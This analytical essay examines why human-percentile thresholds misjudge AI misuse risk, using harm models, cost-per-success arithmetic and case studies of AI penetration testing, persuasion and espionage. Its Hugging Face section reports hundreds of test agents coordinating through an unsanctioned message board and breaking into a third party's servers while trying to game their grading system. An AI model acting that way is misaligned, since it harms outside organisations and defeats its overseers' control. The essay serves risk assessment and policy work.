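The evidence for these benefits is also indirect, because tournaments measure accuracy, not whether anyone made better decisions. Still, the developers' choice not to set a threshold is reasonable for now. A forecast doesn't give an attacker a weapon or access to a computer network, and defenders can use the same forecasts to prepare. That choice would be harder to defend if a model could also choose and carry out long plans in secret, since its forecasts would then guide its own actions.

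## How do cost, speed and parallel copies change what a percentile means?

A percentile compares one piece of work by a model with one by a person. But anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of a model at once, often for less per copy than a specialist charges. A model that ranks below most people can therefore add more harm, if run in many copies, than one that ranks above nearly all of them.

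### A simple model of harm

The expected harm from one kind of attack over a year is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × damage per success.

The harm AI adds is this product when attackers use AI minus the product when they don't. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break nine kinds of cyberattack into these four factors, starting from a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI.

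Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. AI might change this in several ways.

| Situation | Attempts per attacker | Chance of success | Harm per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5% | $10 million | None |
| AI makes each attempt better | 10 | 10% | $20 million | $10 million |
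| AI makes attempts worse but much cheaper | 100 | 2% | $40 million | $30 million |
| AI does work that attackers would have paid people to do | 10 | 5% | $10 million | None |

An evaluator who ranked these AI systems against the human attackers would put the second-row system above them and the third-row system below them, but the third-row system adds three times as much harm as the second. In the last row, AI adds no harm even though criminals use it for every attack, because they would have made the same attacks without it.

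A percentile is partial evidence about the chance that an attack succeeds, which also depends on the target's defences. It doesn't measure how many people would use the model to attack or how often they would try. A more skilled model may also succeed against richer targets, but its percentile doesn't show how much those targets could lose.

The factors that a percentile leaves out matter in practice, because none of the four factors stood out as the main source of added risk across the nine attacks that Murray and colleagues modelled. The cybersecurity experts they consulted disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the other three have no such limit. A percentile therefore helps most with estimating the chance of success,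 which the experts already disagreed about least.

Speed raises the number of attempts an attacker can make in a year, and it can also decide whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose a company fixes a flaw ten days after it is published. An attacker who needs 15 days to build a working attack will be too late, while a model that builds the same attack in one day has nine days to use it. A test that scores only the finished attack would give both the same score.

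### Cost per success

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c / p. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a human hacker succeeds half the time and charges $4,000 a try, while a model succeeds 5% of the time at $50 a try. A success costs an average of $8,000 with the person and $1,000 with the model. The person would score far higher on any test of skill, but an attacker with $80,000 to spend could expect 10 successes from the person and 80 from the model. The model's success rate would have to fall to 0.625% before the two cost the same per success.

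The price of using a model can also change while the model stays the same. If the cost of a try fell from $50 to $5, a success would cost $100, and the model's percentile would not change.

However, the attacker may also have to pay someone to check which attempts worked. If checking costs $350 a try, the model's cost per success rises to ($50 + $350) / 0.05, or $8,000, and it loses its cost advantage. Checking costs little when success is obvious, as with a password that either works or doesn't, but it is expensive when only a specialist can tell a good answer from a plausible one, or when the only test takes weeks in a laboratory. A low success rate is therefore much less of a handicap in hacking than in designing a pathogen.

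### When do repeated attempts help?

A model with a 2% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent tries (1 − 0.98^200). Suppose instead that the model always fails against nine targets in ten and succeeds on 20% of tries against the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one target at random and tries it 200 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because only one target in ten is one the model can beat.

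Real failures fall somewhere between these two cases. Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to have the same gaps and may fail for the same reasons. Evaluators can check for this by running a model many times on each task. With ten tries per task, the model would solve 18% of tasks at least once in the independent case and 9% in the other case, where further tries would add almost nothing.

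The model's fixed limits matter less to an attacker who doesn't care which target falls. With one try at each of 200 different targets, that attacker has a 98% chance of at least one success in both cases, and can expect four. The limits protect the nine targets in ten that are beyond the model, but they do little for the public if a break-in at any of the 200 would do the damage. Because the two cases differ for a single target, pass@k is a fair guide to what repeated attempts can achieve against a specific target only if the tested tasks are as varied as real targets.

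### Scarce skill and scarce labour

Some harms are skill-limited, meaning they are rare because almost nobody is skilled enough to cause them. Designing a new pathogen is probably one, and breaking into a fully hardened browser is another. Other harms are supply-limited, meaning they are rarer than they might be because they take a lot of ordinary work. Plenty of people could commit telephone fraud, for example, but each can make only one call at a time.

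Percentile thresholds tend to be crossed too late when harm is limited by the supply of people to carry it out. Suppose a gang employs 100 callers, who each cheat one person a day, and then replaces them with 10,000 copies of a model that is half as effective. The number of victims rises from 100 a day to 5,000. The model might still rank below nine callers in ten, so it would not reach a threshold at the 50th or 90th percentile.

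With skill-limited harm, the usual error is a false alarm. A model could outscore 95% of specialists and still have no chance of doing what only the best few can do, even if ten thousand copies tried. Comparing the model with those few people would avoid this error, if evaluators could recruit them.

Running many copies of a model can sometimes make up for its lack of skill. If a computer can check every attempt, an attacker can have copies of a mediocre model keep trying until one succeeds. This works much less well without a quick check, such as when choosing which of 200 plausible research plans to pursue.

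### What limits scale?

Adding cheap copies of a model stops helping once something else, such as targets, runs out. A country has only so many power companies, and more copies can't exploit a software flaw on machines that have installed the fix.

Detection makes skill important again. The earlier hacking example allowed 12 attempts. If an attacker can keep trying until defenders shut them out, which happens with probability q after each failure, the chance of success is

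p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If q is 10%, the hacker who succeeds on 50% of tries eventually gets in 91% of the time, and the model that succeeds on 5% of tries gets in 34% of the time. More tries don't raise these odds, because the formula already allows for an unlimited number. The attacker's best response is to move on to other targets, which works until there are none left or the defenders start warning one another.

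Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical work. If growing cells, waiting and repeating failed steps take up 80% of a year-long laboratory project, a model that did everything else instantly would shorten the project by only a fifth. Messaging campaigns are similarly limited by people's attention, because producing a million messages doesn't make anyone read them.

Defenders can also run copies to find and repair flaws. Whether that reduces harm depends on who searches first and how quickly companies can install repairs, so attackers and defenders with equal access to a model may still not be evenly matched.

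### AI agents and professionals on a live network

The best direct comparison of cost and skill is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which used a real university network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses and set several AI agents the same task. They asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and scored the main agents on their first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and the harm it could do.

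Lin and colleagues also built a new agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others and can run several at once on different targets. They tested one version that used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and another that used only GPT-5. The last column below divides the cost of ten hours' work by the number of valid findings, using Lin and colleagues' rate of $60 an hour for a professional.

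| Tester | Professionals outscored | Valid findings | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 10 | 9 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 5 of 10 | 6 | $18 | $30 |
| Professionals | – | 6.9 on average | $60 | $87 |

The version that outscored nine professionals cost about as much per hour as one of them. The cheaper version had only an average score, beating the professional with the fifth-lowest score by 53.2 points to 53.0. But it cost less than half as much per finding as the higher-ranked version, so an evaluator who compared the two by percentile would have misidentified which was the greater source of cheap attacks.

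These costs are rough. At the $2,000 that the professionals actually received, each of their valid findings cost $290, which makes both versions of ARTEMIS look far cheaper. But the agents' costs cover only the use of the models. Someone also had to sort out the false findings, which were five of the 11 that the cheaper version submitted. A researcher watched every agent throughout, ready to stop it. A careful company would have to pay for that supervision, though a criminal might go without it.

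The study gives a clear example of a shared blind spot. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a graphical web page. Both versions of ARTEMIS missed it, because the system worked through typed commands and was poor at using graphical pages. It would probably have missed the flaw in a hundred more runs. The GPT-5 version found the flaw when Lin and colleagues gave it detailed enough hints, so its main difficulty was knowing where to look.

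The professionals had blind spots too. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional had missed, because modern browsers wouldn't open its page and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS could also send another agent to investigate as soon as a scan found something interesting, with up to eight working in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

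Lin and colleagues ran each version of ARTEMIS only once, so the study can't show how much a second or a hundredth copy would add. The ten professionals made 69 valid reports covering 49 different flaws, so each new person usually found something new. If further ARTEMIS runs had mostly found the same flaws again, the cost of each new finding would have risen quickly.

Detection was also largely missing, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals had ten hours, whereas a normal test lasts one or two weeks, and there were too few of them for firm statistical conclusions. The models are also more than a year old, so their prices and ranks are a poor guide to those of late 2026. On the same task, GPT-5 outscored five professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's own coding tool and none in a third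 system, so its rank also depended on the software.

### The cost of persuading a voter

If political persuasion is a supply-limited harm, cheap AI conversations should make it much less expensive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, some participants chatted with a Claude model that argued for a policy, while others watched a persuasive video or a real campaign advertisement. The chatbot and the videos changed opinions by about the same amount. In the first experiment, both immediately raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, an effect that fell to about 5 points a month later.

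Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of reaching people outside a survey. For advertisements, they used $50 per 1,000 views, the rate campaign staff reported from the 2024 election. They also asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain when viewers weren't paid to watch carefully. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and Chen and colleagues used 1%. For chatbots, they ran small recruitment campaigns and assumed that all of the 5-point effect would remain.

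| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect, in points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement, 1% of effect kept | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video advertisement, 14% of effect kept | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, recruited by a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 reward for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

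Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. In the second row, which uses the median expert's answer, ordinary campaigning is cheaper. Even if campaigning costs $100, chatbots stop being cheaper if they keep less than about half to three-quarters of their survey effect, depending on the recruitment method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people on the survey panel engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. The estimates are better evidence that the two methods cost roughly the same than that either is cheaper.

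Of the $3.68, about 5 cents went on running the model and nearly all the rest on finding someone willing to talk. A free model would therefore reduce the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to about $73, whereas a model twice as persuasive would halve it. Cheap copies were the model's great advantage in the invented hacking example, but they hardly matter here because finding people to talk to is the main expense. The newer models that beat professional canvassers may therefore have lowered the cost per persuaded voter considerably, if people are willing to talk to them.

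Few people were willing to have these conversations in 2025. The Meta advertisement with a reward reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. That is fewer than one in 100, compared with the one in 20 assumed in the earlier example of an election campaign. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes if the same rate held for 130 million American adults. The survey panel was cheaper but had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes. A university placed the advertisements, and a political campaign might get an even lower response.

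Messages on social media avoid part of this problem because nobody has to agree to a conversation, but people still have to pay attention to them. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* describes a network of fake accounts that used ChatGPT to produce cartoons and short posts against American data centres. The network had enough material to post, but OpenAI says it achieved almost nothing. One failed operation doesn't prove that such campaigns never work.

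### A largely automated espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

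AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic describes one sequence in which the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one operator could in principle run about 25 such attacks at once. An attacker can therefore make many more attempts while still making the important decisions.

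The ratio is an upper limit, because it leaves out the work of checking. According to Anthropic, the model often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to verify everything it reported. The campaign's length and intensity also led to its detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

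If "a handful" means about five, the group got into one target in six. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the same group would have done with human hackers. The group was well funded and professionally organised, so it could probably have attacked at least some of these organisations anyway. A fair estimate of the harm from AI would subtract those attacks. Anthropic gives no costs either. The campaign is good evidence that AI did most of the work in a real operation, but it doesn't show whether the group broke into more organisations as a result.

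A percentile would not have helped much to predict it either. The group relied mainly on standard, freely available security tools and spent most of its own development work connecting them to the model. An agent that was merely competent with common tools could have done much of this work if it could keep working on several targets at once.

### Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face

No human attacker started the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied what happened over six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to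 communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so more attempts or more copies couldn't help on those tasks. Instead of giving up, agents looked for a way to trick the system they believed would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked.

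The message board let agents share findings, which changed the odds that repeated attempts would succeed. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of working out each step. If the agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes all three is about 1 in 11,000. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one agent solves a given step is 97%, and the chance that the group completes all three is 91%. These invented figures assume that the agents' failures are independent, but they show how a group can succeed even if every member would score close to zero when tested alone.

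On July 10, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them on the agents' shared board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. About 11 hours later, a different agent ran its own code on the company's servers. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in. OpenAI found that the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to limited internal data.

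Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent had to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result, which no lone agent could have done. But Wijk and colleagues had no comparison group of agents working separately, and they concede that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. They also relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and say it made mistakes.

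Results did not scale smoothly with the number of agents either. Agents duplicated one another's work, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes ended in conflict. They had not found a general way to fool the grading system, which was their real aim, by the time the study period ended on July 13. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, so nobody knows how far they would otherwise have got. OpenAI rightly warns organisations not to assume that "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers" will hold attackers back, but these agents evidently had coordination limits too.

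The cost of the attack is unknown because OpenAI withheld details of the agents' budgets. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues alone used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. The first term of the harm model, the number of attackers, is also hard to apply to this incident. No person wanted to attack Hugging Face, so a count of malicious people would have been zero. A developer that runs tens of thousands of persistent agents needs to count them as possible attackers too.

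Detection worked better at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security alerts detected the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It had cut the attackers off by July 13. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms about related behaviour in late June and early July, but the company didn't connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, after Hugging Face had announced it.

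Hugging Face almost lacked the tools its attackers had. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which it could run on its own machines. The attacking agents had been running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do.

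## What could replace or supplement a human-relative threshold?

A model first outscored the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2024. A threshold set at that median can't separate o3, which gave beginners little help in a laboratory, from GPT-6.2 Astra, whose effect on beginners nobody has measured. The two models' scores still differ, so only the human threshold has stopped being useful. In cybersecurity, the tests are also becoming too easy. Leading models solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles widely used by developers.

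*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 common benchmarks show signs of saturation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding on releases.

Evaluators could raise the threshold to the level of the best expert or a team of experts, but models would soon pass that too. They could also study how a model solves tasks, because two models may reach the same score in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses records of older models' work to predict a newer model's performance on harder tasks, and warns that this can fail when new models work very differently. These methods measure ability more finely, but decisions about safeguards also depend on how that ability could lead to harm.

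### Putting a limit on expected harm

The most direct option is to limit the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of barring a system from raising the chance of criminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Aviation has had such limits for decades. In the United States, failures that prevent safe flight and landing may happen no more than once per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly limit capability instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers measure risk against inconsistent baselines, one of which is human performance.

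In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to work out minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks, they apply a version of the previous section's harm model to ten kinds of attack and add up the results.

Their example is Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among the ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these succeed:

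16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

Across all ten kinds of attack, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model. About 73% of this comes from attacks that need little skill, and less than 1% from the most sophisticated attacks. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they say the large share for low-skill attacks is a modelling choice rather than a finding. If that share is right, how a model ranks against the best hackers hardly affects the total.

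The calculation also counts only extra attempts and assumes that criminals already sending phishing messages get no better at it. If their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion. It also assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. Anterola and colleagues estimate that if defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

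The method's main advantage over a percentile is that it takes account of who can use the model.

| Form of release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

The model's human percentile would be the same in every row, but the differences between the rows are guesses. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting customers removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers, and they cite no measurement for it. They compare the totals with the $1 billion figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risks, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year of small ones. To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public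 access allows, which Anterola and colleagues offer as a target for auditors to check. The only result they defend firmly is that the total for public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year.

### Minimum thresholds for three risks

For cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum defined by a task rather than a dollar amount. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network at all, with a budget of 100 million tokens. They say this minimum would stand even if their harm figures changed. No model had completed the attack before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for the stronger Mythos Preview to cross, although the company chose to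 withhold the model from general release. If both companies had been bound by the proposed minimum, both models would have needed stronger safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. This doesn't help, because with the type of interval they use, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts: a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of meeting the requirement in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues rightly want the number of attempts fixed in advance, but they should also require more than one success.

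Failure is also weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. The leading models already exceed this minimum, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's much harder Zero Energy range in every completed run. The minimum can still flag models from less advanced developers. For the leading models, Anterola and colleagues suggest higher thresholds, such as breaking into hardened targets without help.

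They could not set a minimum for biology. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. If attackers have a 1% chance at one stage, the whole attack can't have more than a 1% chance, however much a model helps with the others. Attackers are more likely to get through a stage if they have several routes through it. For example, two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance together.

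The field lacks good expert estimates of how much AI changes each stage. No published study covers the whole chain stage by stage, compares it with an explicit baseline and is accepted by several companies. Experts would also have no modern record of sophisticated attacks to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe what a threshold might look like. It could apply once simulations gave at least a 10% chance that AI had doubled attackers' overall success, provided that the gain came from stages that depend on materials or practical skill. Models would also have to score above virologists, but they already do, so this condition would no longer affect whether the threshold was met.

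For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the pace of progress, rather than on harm or a comparison with people. A company would cross it if AI made the company's progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. That minimum adds 12 months of progress, (5 − 1) × 3, the same as a year at Anthropic's doubled pace, (2 − 1) × 12. The researchers measure progress with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and can add new ones as old ones saturate.

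On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so it did not cross the line. However, under this rule a company could progress at four times the trend for years without ever crossing the line, even though it would be far past Anthropic's own threshold. The rule also responds late, because the progress it measures happened before the new model could help with research.

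### From a benchmark score to a probability

Most of the inputs in these cyber estimates are the researchers' own guesses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a more careful way to produce them in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to make claims such as, if a model scores above a certain level, there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion. People can later compare such a claim with what happened, which they can't do with a word like "significantly".

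In December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts saw benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined an AI system that could solve it and all the easier ones, then estimated how many criminals would attack, how often, how likely they were to succeed at each step and how much damage they would do. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The experts then discussed their disagreements online and answered again separately.

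A computer combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplying the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible losses. The method still uses human performance, because Murray and colleagues rank the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, but it doesn't require assuming that danger begins where a model outperforms that team.

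The spread widened as the imagined AI became more capable, and very large losses became more prominent. Multiplying the factors also compounds the experts' disagreements. Suppose each of four factors could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 81.

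If a limit is based on experts' estimates of added harm, a few extreme answers can decide whether a model crosses it. If eight experts expect $100 million of added harm and the ninth expects $10 billion, the average is $1.2 billion but the median is $100 million. The model would cross a $1 billion limit on the average but not on the median, so the rule must state which one applies. The average is the right measure of expected harm, but using it here would let one expert's answer decide the outcome.

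Experts are also scarce. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a Claude model that played five different experts. They tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of added risk could differ from the human ones more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and this advice applies even more strongly to the eight scenarios that had no human panel.

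Most of these models also treat their factors as independent, although ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out this weakness in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each factor changes the probability of others. These networks can include defences, and they give the probability of crossing a stated level of harm. But they require even more guesses, because a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

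### Fixed tasks and measured help

An absolute task threshold avoids most of these estimates by naming a harmful task and a success rate. AISI's 32-step attack is one such task. For their malicious insider case, Gekker and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's code can spread through a network with a high probability of escaping standard security software. Evaluators need a realistic copy of the target, a fixed budget and enough attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, they would need 29 failures in a row.

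The main weakness is that the test is an imperfect copy of the real task. A model may fail in the real world because of defences the test left out, or succeed there because it has more time and money. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a margin of safety for such uncertainty. For instance, if a 10% success rate would be dangerous, a developer might act at 2%. In biology, nobody can run the complete harmful task even as a test, so evaluators must use harmless parts of it.

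An uplift threshold is based on how much a model helps people in trials, rather than on how the model performs a fixed task. Anthropic, for example, had set a twofold improvement as a warning sign in trials where people wrote plans for biological work. Anterola and colleagues report that people did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5. Experts then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and their results came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was below the warning level.

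A ratio can also mislead, because doubling a success rate of 0.1% adds one success per 1,000 attempts, while doubling a rate of 20% adds 200. An uplift threshold should therefore also state the increase in percentage points. The greatest difficulty with such a threshold is collecting the data. As the laboratory trial with beginners showed, reliable results can require hundreds of participants and many weeks, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Researchers also cannot recruit a hostile state's hackers for a trial.

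Uplift trials suit risks in which a person does the work with a model's help. A model that is good at teaching an attacker might never complete a harmful task by itself, so an absolute threshold could miss it. An uplift trial would miss a model that causes harm with no human attacker, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A developer worried about both risks needs an absolute threshold as well as uplift trials.

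### Evidence from real use

Developers and governments can also watch what happens after release. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that incident monitoring can provide the evidence needed to set, refine and enforce limits. A rule might require stronger safeguards after a certain number of confirmed attacks carried out mostly by a model, or after a sharp rise in ransom payments or insurance claims. Such a rule needs no assumption about how test scores carry over to the real world.

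Actual losses could also expose bad forecasts. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses stay flat, either the risk model is wrong or attackers aren't yet making full use of the AI. Smaller changes are harder to detect because total losses are so uncertain. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate for Mythos Preview is 14% of their baseline for global cybercrime, but that baseline could be wrong by a factor of two in one direction and five in the other. Reported losses are more exact but cover far less. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion from complaints in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate.

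Jackson and colleagues describe further problems. Victims and developers don't report everything, and public records of software flaws usually omit whether AI helped find them. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, there will be fewer attacks made without it for comparison, so trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift.

Incident data arrives after the harm, which is its greatest weakness. That may be acceptable for fraud, where thousands of small losses can reveal a trend before a catastrophe, but not for an engineered pandemic. Near misses, such as blocked requests or a failed attack, can give earlier warning, but only if companies share them.

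### The case for a simple human line

Supporters of percentile thresholds can fairly object that calculating expected harm replaces a measurement with guesses. Evaluators can find a percentile just by giving people and a model the same test, but to calculate expected harm they also have to estimate how many people want to attack and how much damage they would do. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds in principle, describe current risk estimates as "highly unreliable" and warn that companies may have an incentive to make them artificially low. A company that wants to release a model would find it much harder to explain away a test in which the model beat 95 of 100 experts than to halve its estimate of the number of attackers, which no one could easily prove wrong.

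Gekker and colleagues add that experts should debate a threshold while they are designing it, not after the results are in. They too prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

The objection is right that the estimates are weak, but a percentile threshold depends on them too. Anyone who decides that danger starts at the 90th percentile has guessed at attackers, attempts and damage without writing the guess down, so nobody can find the mistake if it is too low or too high. Simple thresholds are also hard to keep under pressure. Anthropic dropped its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher within a month of admitting that it had become hard to rule out that a model had reached it.

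A simple threshold doesn't have to involve a comparison with people either. "Completed the 32-step attack at least twice in 20 attempts" is as easy to check as a percentile, and evaluators don't have to recruit anyone. Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk estimates to set a capability threshold in advance, then making decisions mainly by that threshold. This keeps most of the protection against last-minute argument and lets others criticise the guesses behind the threshold. The approach is workable for cybersecurity today, but risk estimates in biology are so poor that developers will probably have to keep relying on expert judgement and comparisons with people for some time.

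### A specification with four measures

Suppose a developer must decide whether each of two models, A and B, is safe to release to the public or should go only to vetted customers. An evaluator builds 40 simulated company networks with automatic defences. An attempt succeeds if it steals a particular file, which costs almost nothing to check. Thirty professional hackers each attack four networks, at $2,000 per attempt. Each model gets up to ten attempts on every network, but its attempts on a network end early if the defences lock it out.

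The evaluator also recruits 300 novices and gives each of them one network. A hundred work without AI, and 2% of them succeed. The other 200 can spend up to $300 using one of the models. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| Human rank | Above 27 of 30 | Above 3 of 30 | – |
| Cost per attempt | $3,000 | $30 | $2,000 |
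| Cost per success | $7,500 | $500 | $8,000 |
| Networks broken into within ten attempts | 45% | 38% | Not tested |
| Novices who succeed with the model | 5% | 31% | – |

Under a rule that restricts any model above the 75th percentile of professionals, the developer would restrict A and release B.

Suppose the developer had instead agreed to restrict a model if either of two conditions was met. The first is that the model breaks into at least a fifth of the networks within ten attempts, at a cost of less than $2,000 per success. The one-fifth minimum matters because a model that reliably broke into the same two networks but no others would also have a low cost per success, yet would threaten few real companies. The second condition is that the novice trial can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate. The developer would still report how the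 model ranks against humans, but that rank wouldn't trigger a restriction.

B meets both conditions because it is cheap, works against varied targets, and raises novices' success by 29 points, with an interval of about 20 to 38. A meets neither condition, since its successes cost almost as much as a professional's and it raises novices' success by 3 points, with an interval of about −2 to 8. The developer would therefore restrict B and release A, the reverse of the decision based on rank.

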